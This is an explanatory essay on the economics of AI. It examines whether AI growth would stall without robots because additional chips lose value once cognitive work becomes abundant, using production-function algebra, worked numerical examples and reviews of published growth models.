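# Would AI growth stall without robots? The falling value of additional AI chips

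## The claim that AI without bodies would run out of profitable work

AI companies train and run their models on specialised processors, or AI chips, usually counted in units of one type, Nvidia's H100. Another chip is worth buying as long as the thinking it does earns more than the chip costs to own and run. Suppose AI learned to do nearly all the thinking in the economy but had no robots. Thinking would become abundant while physical labour and machines stayed scarce. Each additional chip would earn less, until investors stopped adding chips and AI growth slowed to whatever pace physical constraints allowed.

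Benjamin Todd (2026) makes this claim in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He writes that without robots, the runaway growth of AI "fizzles out" once disembodied intelligence has no further use, perhaps because "everyone already has 100 PhDs checking every tiny decision". One more chip would then bring in less revenue than it cost to make.

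### The argument step by step

*The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, by the neuroscientist Körding and the labour economist Marinescu, divides all work in the economy into cognitive and physical. Cognitive work, such as programming, analysing accounts or managing a team by video call, can be done entirely by processing information. Physical work needs a body or a machine to act on matter at a particular place. Many jobs involve both. A plumber, for example, has to work out why a sink leaks and then crawl under it. Physical capacity is everything available for acting on matter, including human hands, robots, machines and factories, so a world without robots still has a great deal of it.

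With those terms the claim runs as follows.

1. An AI chip with good enough software can do a skilled employee's cognitive work. The independent researcher Carl Shulman, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024), puts the calculating power of an H100 close to that of a human brain, though with less memory. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the work people do.)
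2. The chip earns far more than it costs. In Todd's illustration it costs about $2 an hour to run and, doing a knowledge worker's job, brings in $20 or even $200.
3. Companies buy more chips. The new chips earn revenue that pays for the next batch, and AI workers help to speed up chip production.
4. Thinking becomes abundant relative to physical capacity. At first the change is tiny: by Shulman's reckoning, 10 million more H100s would raise the world's stock of thinking from 8 billion brains' worth to 8.01 billion. But Todd estimates that the computing power available for AI doubles roughly every year, and at that rate 10 million becomes 8 billion in under ten years. Factories grow more slowly. Körding and Marinescu note that large manufacturing projects take more than two years to build on average.
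5. The marginal value of a chip falls. This is the extra output, in money per hour or year, from adding one more chip to those already running. Electric light is a familiar case: the first lamp in a house changes the evening, and the fiftieth changes almost nothing.
6. Buying stops at the stopping point, the stock of chips at which the marginal value of a chip has fallen to the cost of owning and running it. Chips last four to six years by Todd's figures, so factories would go on making replacements. The stock would no longer grow.
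7. From then on the economy grows at the pace of physical capacity. Each new machine or pair of hands gives AI something more to direct, and a few more chips become worth buying.

A version of this has already happened with arithmetic. People once earned a living as "computers", doing sums by hand. Machines now do billions of times as much of that work, but Shulman points out that the extra sums are worth far less than billions of times those people's wages, because the other inputs that calculation is combined with did not grow as much. He does not treat this as a forecast for AI, because calculation was one narrow task and he expects the return on computing to rise as machines take on more of the tasks around it.

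### Complements and substitutes

Whether the value of a chip falls to its cost depends on how thinking and physical capacity combine. Complements are inputs that need each other. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on an economics blog, quotes the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who gives the example of an air force that needs both planes and pilots. Hiring more pilots does little good once the planes run out. Amodei proposes asking which other factors become limiting when there is a very large amount of intelligence. Such a factor is a bottleneck, an input so scarce that adding more of the others raises output very little.

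Some thinking can substitute for physical work, just as a video call can replace a business trip. A chemist with a good simulation runs fewer experiments, and a haulage firm with a better route plan needs fewer lorries. If most physical work were like this, abundant thinking would make up for a shortage of physical labour, and chips might keep paying for themselves indefinitely.

Körding and Marinescu argue that thinking and physical work are complements. A batter with an infinitely clever brain would still miss some balls, because some are out of reach and others come too fast. A school with perfect lesson plans from AI would still need a teacher in the room; as evidence, they cite the worse results of American school districts that taught remotely during the COVID pandemic. These examples show that bodies matter in particular jobs, but not how far thinking can replace them across a whole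 economy. Körding and Marinescu accept that their forecast depends on how far it can, and that someone should measure this.

### A fast loop and a slow one

The claim also assumes that AI grows very quickly to begin with. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the improvement of AI. An industrial explosion is the physical counterpart, in which robots and automated factories build more robots and factories, which then build still more.

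*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from the Oxford institute Forethought, expects the industrial loop to start later and run more slowly at first. Cognitive tasks are easier to automate, partly because they leave documents and recordings for AI to learn from, while data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. A company can also run millions of copies of a powerful model as soon as it is trained, but factories will need years to build millions of humanoid robots, even after someone perfects one. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also expects a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help build the first sophisticated general-purpose robots.

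The claim depends on this delay. If robots multiplied as fast as chips, physical capacity would keep up and there would be no glut of thinking. The longer the delay, the more likely chips are to reach their stopping point before the robots arrive.

### Shulman's answer to permanently disembodied AI

Much of the argument goes back to Shulman, though he does not believe its pessimistic version. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023, he described a period with superb AI and few robots, in which people are "more valuable for their hands than their heads". In this AI-directed human labour, an untrained person wears a headset with a smartphone, and the AI watches through the camera and talks them through each movement. Shulman guessed that hand motions make up about a tenth of work today, because even on a factory floor people spend most of their time looking and deciding. A rich country that moved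 its office staff into manual tasks could therefore expand its supply of manual labour about tenfold.

A year later, the 80,000 Hours interviewer Rob Wiblin asked Shulman about economists' reasons for doubting explosive growth, including the assumption that AI will "forever remain disembodied". Shulman accepted much of this. If nobody could ever make capable robots, he said, every human worker would eventually provide hands and other bodily services for AI. But he expected the economy to expand enormously before then, since most wages do not pay for lifting and moving things. An AI directing a person by phone could replace engineers, managers and many doctors.

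Shulman also rejected the premise that AI would remain without bodies. He agreed with Wiblin that there was no particular reason to think robots with human physical abilities would stay out of reach for good, citing past improvements in the technology and the example of animals, which show what is physically possible. He thought a sceptic would do better to argue about speed, by trying to show that robot and solar manufacturing are already close to their limits, so that the machine economy might need two or four years to double.

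Others go further and doubt that AI would stay without bodies. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an AI able to do every remote job can also operate a robot, because remote jobs already include real-time control and spatial reasoning. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Steering a machine is therefore cognitive work, and a disembodied AI lacks machines to steer. The economist Chad Jones, in an interview with Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), suggests that AI could help fill that gap by designing better robots and working out in simulation how to make a hand that grips like a human one.

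One objection to this concerns hardware. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* compares the roughly 17,000 touch receptors of a human hand with the 94 sensors on a hand made by the Chinese robot maker Unitree. If that gap matters for ordinary jobs, better control software will not be enough, and someone will have to invent and mass-produce better hands. That would lengthen the delay, but it gives no reason to think the delay would be permanent. The incentive to end it would be very large, because a shortage of robots would make each additional robot more valuable even as it lowered the value of additional chips. Todd expects robotics to become the world's most profitable activity at this stage.

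### Three different things called a stall

Writers use "saturates", "plateaus" and "fizzles out" for events that need not happen together.

If physical capacity never grew and thinking could not substitute for it, the economy's output would approach a maximum, just as a kitchen with one oven can roast only so many chickens in an evening, however well someone plans the menu. Körding and Marinescu describe this case, but they also say that if physical capacity grows slowly, output keeps rising at a lower rate. A ceiling requires the number of hands and machines to stay fixed permanently, which is a much stronger assumption than a shortage of robots.

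Adding chips may become unprofitable even while it would still increase output. If a chip costs $2 an hour to own and run but would add only $1.50 an hour to the world's output, nobody would buy it, because it would lose 50 cents an hour. If the cost fell to $1 an hour, buying would resume. The number of chips at which buying stops therefore rises whenever chips get cheaper or physical capacity expands, and it could be slightly above today's stock or many thousands of times higher.

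Whether AI itself stops improving depends on research as well as on sales. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) models AI labour as the computing power devoted to AI research multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If the computing power stays constant, gains in efficiency can still feed on themselves, because more efficient software gets more research out of the same chips. Whether they do depends on Todd's question of whether the algorithms at least double in quality when research effort doubles but the number of chips stays the same.

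So models could keep improving after companies stopped adding chips, or companies could keep buying chips for years to serve new customers with models that no longer improve. Todd's sentence conflates a halt in AI progress with a halt in chip buying. He says the intelligence explosion fizzles out because the revenue from an additional chip falls. That is a reason to expect companies to stop adding chips, but it is a reason to expect AI progress to stop only if progress needs an ever larger stock of chips.

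Better software also has two opposing effects on a chip's value to its buyer. Each chip does more thinking, but the total supply of thinking grows, which lowers the price of each unit.

### Robots as customers for thinking and as builders of chips

Robots would postpone a stall in two ways, which are often conflated. On the demand side, they make AI's thinking more valuable. An AI that can plan a thousand building sites is worth little if there are only enough crews for ten, but much more if robots can staff the rest. Robots therefore raise the value of additional chips, just as extra planes raise the value of additional pilots in Amodei's air force example.

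On the supply side, robots make chips, power plants and factories cheaper and faster to build. Forethought expects an industrial explosion to speed up the intelligence explosion in turn, because energy and computing power would quickly become more plentiful. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes the physical work needed to make and run a chip: mining quartz, turning it into silicon, etching the circuits, and keeping the power stations running. As long as people do all this work, their number and skills limit how quickly the stock of chips can grow. Electricity alone could become a serious constraint. Todd estimates that AI data centres use about 1% of the world's supply. If their consumption kept doubling every year, then within about eight years builders would have to add more generating capacity in one year than the whole world has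 now.

AI growth can slow even when every chip is highly profitable, if builders cannot put up chip factories and power plants fast enough. Buyers then queue and the price of renting a chip stays high. If AI instead has too few people or robots to direct, chips stand idle and the rental price falls towards a chip's running cost. Rental prices therefore help to show which cause is responsible when chip deliveries slow.

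## Theory: when one more chip stops paying for itself

Economists describe how inputs combine with a production function, a formula that gives output for any quantities of the inputs. The argument about a stall needs only two inputs: C, the cognitive work that people and chips do in a year, and P, physical capacity. A standard formula for output, Y, is

Y = [αC^ρ + (1 − α)P^ρ]^(1/ρ)

α (alpha) is the weight of cognitive work. If C and P both start at 1, α is also the share of all income that initially goes to cognitive work. ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma) = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is near 0, the inputs combine in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. When σ is very large, they are interchangeable, like brown eggs and white eggs. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = C^α × P^(1−α).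 The formula is called constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, because σ stays the same however large C and P become.

Körding and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, build their forecast on this formula. Matthew Barnett also uses it in an essay for the research group Epoch AI, with remote workers as one input and on-site workers as the other. Two other economics papers, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), also treat physical action and the information that directs it as complements, but they count chips as physical equipment, alongside lorries and lathes. That grouping suits questions about the economy as a whole, but it cannot show chips losing value relative to other machines because it adds them all together.

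### The buying rule

Suppose the world adds a little cognitive work and leaves physical capacity as it is. Differentiating Y with respect to C gives αC^(ρ−1) × Y^(1−ρ), and since 1 − ρ equals 1/σ, this simplifies to

marginal value of cognitive work = α(Y/C)^(1/σ)

Output per unit of cognitive work, Y/C, falls as C grows because physical capacity has not grown with it. The exponent determines how much this fall reduces the marginal value. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so halving Y/C cuts the marginal value to a quarter. At σ = 4 the exponent is a quarter, and the same halving cuts it by only 16%.

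Multiplying this by the cognitive work one chip does in an hour gives the marginal value of a chip. Buyers stop adding chips when that value falls to the chip's hourly cost.

That rule assumes many competing buyers. A company that owned most of the world's chips would stop sooner, because each new chip would lower the price it could charge for the use of all its others. Buyers who foresaw the fall in chips' value would also stop sooner, since a chip has to earn back its cost over several years.

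### A worked example

Let α be 0.34. Two different calculations give about this figure. Barnett used the language model GPT-4o to classify the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and found that people could do 34% of them remotely. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, start from labour's two-thirds share of US output and assume that half of it pays for cognitive tasks, which gives one-third.

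Suppose a chip initially does work worth $100 an hour and rents for $2 an hour. The value of its work can fall fifty-fold before buyers stop adding chips. With physical capacity fixed and σ = 0.5, doubling the world's cognitive work lowers the value of a chip's work to $36 an hour. At five times the starting amount of cognitive work, that value is about $7.50, and at 10.2 times it falls to the $2 rent. The table gives the result for other values of σ, with every quantity relative to a starting level of 1.

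| σ | Cognitive work when buying stops | Output at that point | Output with unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.8 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 10.2 | 1.44 | 1.52 |
| 0.75 | 43 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 375 | 7.5 | no ceiling |
| 1.2 | about 32,000 | about 290 | no ceiling |
| 4 | buying never stops | – | no ceiling |

The last column shows the limit as C grows without bound. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so C^ρ shrinks towards zero and only the physical term remains. Output then approaches P multiplied by (1/(1 − α))^(σ/(1−σ)). At σ = 0.5 that multiplier is 1/0.66, a gain of at most 52%. Jones and Tonetti derive the same expression for an economy in which some tasks become infinitely cheap and the rest don't change. With their one-third share for cognitive work, making that work infinitely productive raises output by 50% at σ = 0.5 and to 3.38 times its starting level at σ = 0.75.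 At σ = 0.3, the value they prefer, output rises by less than a fifth.

At σ = 4, the chip's value levels off near $70 an hour because output can keep growing on cognitive work alone. For any σ above 1, the value settles at α^(1/(σ−1)) times its starting level. This is above one-fiftieth of the starting level, the point at which buying stops, only if σ is above about 1.28. If σ is between 1 and 1.28, buying still stops eventually, but only after enormous growth.

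The other assumptions matter less than σ. If a chip starts out earning $20 an hour, one of the figures in Todd's illustration, buying stops at 4.3 times the initial cognitive work with σ = 0.5 and at 33 times with σ = 1. If it starts at $200, his other figure, buying stops at 14.6 and about 1,070 times. A larger α mostly raises the ceiling on output. Barnett cites an earlier finding that jobs people can do entirely from home account for 46% of US wages. With α = 0.46 and σ = 0.5, output could rise by up to 85%, but buying would stop at 12 times the initial cognitive work, hardly later than with the smaller α. At σ = 1, the larger α delays the stopping point more, from 375 to about 1,400 times.

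With Shulman's 8 billion brains and one H100 per brain, reaching 10.2 times the initial amount would take about 74 billion H100s, and reaching 375 times would take 3 trillion. Both figures are too high, since most of what people think about is not paid work. But if the stock of chips doubled every year from 10 million, it would reach the first number in about 13 years and the second in about 18. The multiple for σ = 1 would therefore come only about five years after the multiple for σ = 0.5, but output would be up 650% instead of 44%.

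### Why the number of chips follows physical capacity

Dividing both sides of the production function by C gives

Y/C = [α + (1 − α)(P/C)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

C and P now appear on the right only as a ratio, so the marginal value of cognitive work depends only on C/P. If physical capacity doubles, cognitive work can also double before the value of a chip falls to the same level. At σ = 0.5, the stopping point moves from 10.2 to 20.4 units. The number of chips slightly more than doubles, because people supplied 1 of the original 10.2 units and chips have to supply all the additional work.

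This result holds for any production function with constant returns to scale, not just the CES formula. Constant returns to scale means that doubling all the inputs doubles output. Land and minerals complicate this a little, because nobody can double them. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put the share of income going to natural resources below 5%. If that share stayed at 5%, doubling everything else would raise output by about 93%, and the number of chips worth owning would not quite double.

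Once buying reaches the stopping point, the stock of chips grows about as fast as physical capacity. Körding and Marinescu report that the amount of capital in use in the United States grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. If physical capacity grew at that rate, the stock of chips would go from doubling every year to doubling about every 21 years.

People can also increase physical capacity by changing jobs. Barnett assumes that half of the remote workers whom AI displaces move to on-site work. If 34 of every 100 workers are remote, 17 would join the 66 already on site, an increase of 26%. The ceiling on output at σ = 0.5 would rise by the same proportion, from 1.52 to 1.91 times the starting level. This is close to the doubling of US output that Barnett reports for his pessimistic case. AI-directed human labour would raise the ceiling in the same way, and by more if headsets made newcomers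 as productive as trained workers.

### Cheaper chips and better software

If the hourly cost of a chip halves from $2 to $1, the chip's value can fall a hundred-fold before buying stops. At σ = 0.5, the stopping point rises from 10.2 to 14.6 times the initial cognitive work. Reaching it takes 48% more chips, but each costs half as much, so total chip spending falls by about a quarter. At σ = 1, the stopping point nearly triples, to about 1,070, and spending rises by 43%.

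Software that doubles the work each chip does has the same effect on the price of cognitive work, and therefore on the stopping point. But any given amount of work then takes half as many chips. The number of chips worth owning falls by about a quarter at σ = 0.5 and rises by 43% at σ = 1.

For the owner of an existing chip, the extra work outweighs the lower price at first. At σ = 0.5, this holds until total cognitive work reaches about 2.5 times its starting level, after which the lower price outweighs the extra work.

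Software improvements also take effect faster than hardware improvements, because they apply to every chip already running, while hardware improvements reach only new ones. *GATE* (2025), a simulation model of AI automation, includes this difference. A jump in software efficiency could thus suddenly take the world past the point where one more chip pays for itself. Owners would have too many chips, and nobody would buy more until old ones wore out or physical capacity caught up. AI would be more capable than before, so fast progress in AI could directly cause a halt in chip buying.

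### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast-growing productivity, such as farming, tend to take a shrinking share of national income, while slow-improving services take a growing share. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. In the two-input model, cognitive work's share of income shrinks in the same way when σ is below 1. In the worked example at σ = 0.5, it falls from 34% to under 5% by the time buying stops, because the price of cognitive work has fallen fifty-fold while its quantity has risen only tenfold. With σ = 4, the same tenfold increase raises the share to 74%. Barnett compares that case with British textiles in the Industrial Revolution, which became a larger part of the economy as machines made cloth cheaper.

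In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Aghion, Jones and Jones apply Baumol's idea to automation. In their model, output requires many tasks, and σ between the tasks is below 1, so the scarcest tasks limit total output. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They compare computers, whose speed rose about a hundred-billion-fold after the Second World War, with power stations, which improved modestly and face a physical limit on how much heat an engine can turn into work. Jones gives another example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

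Unlike the simpler two-input formula, a model with many tasks can represent partial automation. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, automating new tasks raises the machines' share of income, while adding more machines to tasks they already do lowers it. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth settles at a steady rate and the machines' share of income settles at about one-third, even though the share of tasks done by people shrinks toward zero. Applied to robots, this means that demand for chips could continue without the sudden arrival of a machine that does everything, as long as machines kept steadily taking over physical tasks.

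A falling share of income can also come with large benefits. Coey (2025) argues that cost disease can hold down total growth while AI transforms whole sectors and greatly raises living standards. If the price of legal advice fell fifty-fold, people would get far more of it, and lawyers' share of the economy would probably shrink. The investor's question is only how much revenue the next chip can earn.

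### Invention

The weakest assumption in the model so far is that a pair of hands is equally productive whatever AI discovers. Abundant cognitive work might produce better tools, stronger materials and faster ways of building, so that the same hands and machines could do more.

A simple way to include this is to replace P with P × C^γ, where γ (gamma) measures how strongly cognitive work raises physical productivity. At γ = 1/3, doubling cognitive work lets the same physical capacity do 26% more. Output then no longer has a ceiling. With σ = 0.5, it approaches 1.52 × P × C^γ, which grows as long as C does.

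The value of a chip still falls unless γ is at least 1. Once cognitive work is abundant, its marginal value is proportional to C^(γ−1), so at γ = 1/3 each thousandfold increase in cognitive work divides that value by 100.

Economists have also estimated the long-run response of technology to research effort across the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek cite a figure of about one-third. A second estimate, which allows for a decline in the average ability of researchers as their numbers grew, is about three-fifths. The figures for computer chips (about 5) and AI software (above 1) are much higher, but progress there mainly makes cognitive work cheaper and does little for physical work such as bricklaying.

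How far invention moves the stopping point depends on who collects the gains. Anyone can use a published idea for free, so the owner of the chip that produced it may receive little. In the worked example at σ = 0.5, buying stops at 10.2 times the initial cognitive work without invention. If inventions benefit everyone and chip owners earn money only from ordinary work, buying stops at about 33 times with γ = 1/3 and about 330 times with γ = 3/5. If chip owners capture the full value of every invention, it stops at about 650 times and about 206,000 times, respectively. Even a modest γ therefore postpones the stall substantially, and patents or public research funding could postpone it further.

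Faster invention may also be less profitable for each inventor. Trammell and Korinek point out that in some growth models, a new product earns profits only until a better one displaces it. If AI sped up the arrival of new products enough, each would be obsolete before it had repaid its research costs.

Aghion and colleagues give invention a stronger role than the formula above does. In their model, the level of machine intelligence sets how fast physical productivity rises, so even a fixed stock of chips would make physical work more productive every year. The number of chips worth owning would then keep rising without any robots. If machine intelligence grew explosively, physical productivity would too.

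They also raise several objections to that version. Useful discoveries may run out, since getting better at finding them does not create more to find. The limits of human memory would matter less, because an AI could master far more of what is already known, but natural laws would constrain it as they constrain people. If those laws meant that physical productivity could at most triple, the model would behave as though P had tripled and then stopped growing. The ceiling on output at σ = 0.5 would return at about 4.5 times the starting level, and chip owners who earned nothing from inventions would stop buying chips once cognitive work reached about 31 times its initial level.

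Invention may also need physical capacity. A new alloy has to go through a furnace before anyone knows whether it works, and adding analysts does not make the furnace heat up faster. Trammell and Korinek suggest that inventors may depend on information from real production, in which case even a large population of brilliant virtual researchers would have to wait for the rest of the economy to grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a similar problem within AI research, where adding chips to run more AI researchers is worth less if the number of people or the computing power for experiments does not keep pace. Bottlenecks like these would make γ shrink as C grew.

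Trammell and Korinek calculate that with an exponent of one-third, automating research alone could not sustain exponential growth with a constant population. In the long run, building more chips would require more physical labour. But they expect that research could speed up greatly before then. They estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the Nvidia processors in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. If a temporary burst of research produced a good robot, it would be enough to end the shortage of physical labour.

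### What the formula holds fixed

The formula has a single kind of output, so it leaves out new products. Jones and Tonetti simplify in a similar way, keeping a fixed list of tasks and treating inventions as new ways of doing old ones, as when farmers went from tilling soil by hand to using an ox and plough, and then a satellite-guided tractor. They note that when tasks are complements, adding another essential task could even reduce output. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to this work, objects to assuming a fixed set of necessary tasks. This is a strong objection because a new product can remove a bottleneck, as when a vaccine replaces weeks of nursing. Other new products, such as a film made for one viewer, might consist almost entirely of cognitive work. If people spent a growing share of their income on these, α would rise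 and more chips would be worth buying. For that to happen, demand for such products would have to keep growing even as they became nearly free.

A constant σ is just as doubtful when C rises a hundredfold or more, and economists already use values from about 0.3 to above 10. Jones and Tonetti give one reason σ might rise. Their value of 0.3 describes how tasks combine while each stays with either people or machines. Over time, firms move tasks from one to the other, which makes labour and capital easier to substitute for each other than 0.3 implies. For example, a builder with unlimited free design work might switch to parts that snap together and need fewer workers on site.

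But σ could also fall. Thinking can replace physical work easily in some uses and hardly at all in others. Cheap cognitive work goes first to the easy uses. As their products become abundant, more of the spending shifts to the hard ones, which lowers σ for the economy as a whole. A σ measured on small changes could then be far too high for large ones.

Finally, C treats all cognitive work as equal in quality. Perhaps no number of average chemists could do the work of one exceptional chemist. Trammell and Korinek give two reasons why more computing power might produce better minds as well as more of them. A company can run many copies of its most capable model, whereas recruiting more human researchers has meant accepting less able ones. Human brains also communicate slowly, while a larger AI system could consider many more ideas at once and find combinations that a committee would miss. Either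 effect would make the value of chips fall more slowly than the worked example suggests.

Each extra copy of the same AI model may add less than the one before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as many complementary tasks, each performed by either human researchers or copies of the best available AI model. In this setting, extra copies speed up the tasks the model can already do but do not help with those it cannot do.

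Turning computing power into useful thinking may itself bring diminishing returns. Körding and Marinescu allow for this with a separate exponent, because doubling the computing power behind an AI model typically makes it less than twice as good. Suppose that doubling computing power raises useful cognitive work by 74%, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.8. Then even at σ = 4, the case in which buying never stopped, a chip's value would fall fifty-fold, though only after the world's computing power had grown about 50-million-fold.

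## Simulated economies: what growth models find when only thinking is automated

The two-input formula keeps almost everything constant while the number of chips grows. In simulated economies, workers can also switch jobs, savers can pay for new machines, and computing can take over one task after another. The results range from output that levels off within a few years to growth of more than 20% a year.

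Much of that range comes from whether the models assume computing can ever do physical work. Kording and Marinescu set σ between cognitive and physical work at 0.6, and Epoch AI's simulation, *GATE*, uses almost the same value, about 0.61, between all tasks in the economy. Output hits a ceiling in Kording and Marinescu's model but grows explosively in *GATE*, because its computing eventually takes over physical tasks as well as cognitive ones.

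### Models in which people keep the physical work

Kording and Marinescu simulate an economy with a physical sector, where people work with ordinary machines, and an intelligence sector, where people and AI divide the cognitive tasks. Workers move between the sectors until both pay the same wage. They measure the stock of AI as effective compute, which is the quantity of computing multiplied by the efficiency of its software. Nobody has measured σ between the two sectors directly, so they take their value of 0.6 from estimates of how easily machines replace workers in American manufacturing.

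In the main simulation, AI takes over a growing share of cognitive tasks, from none to all, while the stocks of AI and machines stay fixed. Wages rise at first because plentiful thinking makes physical workers more productive. Later they fall because former office workers move into physical jobs without any extra machines to use. With the published baseline values, wages peak about a third above their starting level when AI does roughly 30% of cognitive tasks, and are only about 7% above that level when AI does all of them.

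The rise and fall in wages partly reflects how Kording and Marinescu set two weights in the model, one for the importance of physical work in output and one for the importance of machines in physical work. Both weights are hard to estimate from data, and they chose values that would illustrate the pattern. When they raise the weight on physical work from 0.20 to 0.35, wages rise throughout.

A higher σ raises output but lowers wages in the late stages of automation. At σ = 0.5, wages after full automation are higher than before automation began. At σ = 0.9, they are much lower, because virtual services can then replace much of what physical workers offer.

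The fall in wages also depends on the amount of AI staying fixed. In a second set of simulations, AI takes over all cognitive tasks within five years while its stock keeps growing. If the stock doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off. If it doubles every two years, wages rise more slowly, without falling. With this slower AI growth and σ = 1.33, wages dip before full automation and then grow without limit.

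Kording and Marinescu assume that the stock of AI keeps doubling whatever the next unit earns, so its growth never stops in their simulations. But their equations imply a point at which adding more AI would stop being profitable. With the baseline values, output rises almost sixfold as AI takes over the cognitive tasks. If the stock of AI then grew without limit, output would level off at about 18 times its starting level. Suppose a unit of AI earned fifty times its cost when automation was complete, as in the earlier example. The value of a unit would fall to its cost once the stock had grown about thirtyfold, which would take two and a half years if the stock doubled every six months, or ten years if it doubled every two years.

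So even a model built to challenge predictions of explosive growth allows an eighteenfold rise before growth stalls. This ceiling is much higher than the 52% gain in the worked example, partly because cognitive work starts with about three-quarters of all income instead of a third, and partly because every office worker eventually moves to physical work. The eighteenfold rise is not a forecast, because the three-quarters share follows from the illustrative weights.

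Cheaper AI would delay the stopping point. Kording and Marinescu report that the price of using AI for a given task halves about every six months. But near the ceiling, each doubling of the AI stock cuts the value of the next unit to about a third of what it was. If the stock doubled every six months, that value would fall faster than the price.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, also leaves physical work to people. It divides the American workforce into cognitive occupations (62% of workers) and all others, which AI does not affect directly. Tasks are complements, with σ = 0.5. Each scenario specifies how many tasks AI can do, how widely people use it and how much it cuts the cost of a task. The results below are for the start of 2030. The last three columns compare each scenario with an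 economy without AI, which grows by 2% a year.

| Scenario | Share of all tasks done with AI | GDP growth per year | GDP | Cognitive wages | Other wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 2.4% | +1.6% | +0.4% | +1.1% |
| Substantial | 12% | 5.4% | +8.3% | −0.3% | +5.9% |
| Extreme | 30% | 15.4% | +32.4% | −11.5% | +33.6% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios. The growth figures follow from assumptions about AI's abilities and spread, so they are not evidence that such growth is coming. The wage figures show the shortage that the stall argument predicts. In the extreme scenario, wages rise sharply for electricians and care workers and fall for office workers.

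The extreme scenario's growth of 15% a year could not last long if AI automated only cognitive work. At σ = 0.5 and with these income shares, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by about 60% if nothing else changed. If all the displaced workers also moved to other occupations, output would roughly double, which takes about five years at 15% growth. New machines would raise the limit further, and in the extreme scenario the economy has 56% more capital by 2030 than it would without AI.

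Faster invention adds little by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI, because research still depends on physical tasks and its benefits take decades to build up. Korinek and colleagues consider this figure a likely lower bound, because discoveries in their model do not speed up automation.

The return on capital rises from 6.5% to 8.3% in the extreme scenario. This is an average over all capital, including chips, so we can't tell from it whether chips would lose value. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out advances in robotics.

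### Would cheap thinking bring robots?

Kording and Marinescu set no such end date, so the absence of robots matters more to their conclusions. They justify leaving robots out by comparing prices. They report that the average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and that the decline is slowing. The price of computing, by contrast, has halved about every two years for decades.

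A reader commenting on Kording's blog post *Intelligence saturation* objected, much as Binder did, that if robots are limited mainly by their intelligence and less by their hardware, sufficiently intelligent AI should speed up robotics almost as much as office work.

The paper partly allows for this. Kording and Marinescu suggest keeping the same equations but renaming the two sectors the "human domain" and the "machine domain" if robots could replace people at scale. Output would then be limited by whatever was still illegal or too expensive for machines to do, rather than by physical work. They think it unlikely that machines could replace all labour, because complex robots are expensive and regulation could add to the cost.

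Renaming the sectors lets the model describe an economy that already has robots, but it cannot show whether automating thinking would lead to them, because in the equations no amount of AI makes a robot cheaper or better. The new machine domain would contain motors and steel as well as software, so there would be little reason to expect it to double every six months. The reader's objection therefore identifies a missing link in the model, from AI to cheaper or better robots. The strength of that link depends on what is holding robots back.

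Trammell and Korinek describe another way robots could come into use, even if the robots themselves never improve. In one of their models, a robot that can do a person's job always costs the same. At first nobody buys it because people are cheaper. As the economy accumulates machinery and technology improves, workers become more productive and their wages rise. Eventually a robot costs less than the labour it replaces, and firms can then expand the workforce by building robots.

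Rising wages would thus eventually end a shortage of physical labor, provided that a capable robot could be built at some price, but this could take a very long time. Suppose a robot costs ten times as much as the person it would replace. It would become worth buying after about 116 years if wages grew by 2% a year, or about 24 years if they grew by 10%.

### Models in which computing can do everything

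*We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing, though some tasks may need vastly more than others. It also assumes that the total supply of computing grows without limit.

He divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and accessory. If the amount of bottleneck work stays fixed, output can keep growing only if that work becomes infinitely valuable. He suggests that producing energy, delivering goods and housing people are likely bottlenecks. Accessory work, which might include arts and crafts or fine dining, can stay at a fixed level without holding back the economy.

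As computing grows, AI takes on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it. Output then rises in proportion to computing. Suppose each unit of output needs an hour of planning and an hour of lifting, and AI uses one unit of computing for the planning and nine for the lifting. Ten units of computing make one unit of output, and twenty make two. A person who does an hour of lifting frees nine units of computing, so people still add to output, but production no longer requires them.

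Restrepo explains why AI would not keep specialising in planning and leave the lifting to people. The supply of planning would keep growing while the supply of lifting stayed fixed, so owners of computing would earn more by moving some of it into lifting. The same glut of thinking causes the stall in the original argument, but here the surplus computing can be used for lifting. The value of one more unit of computing settles at a constant level, wages stop growing, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

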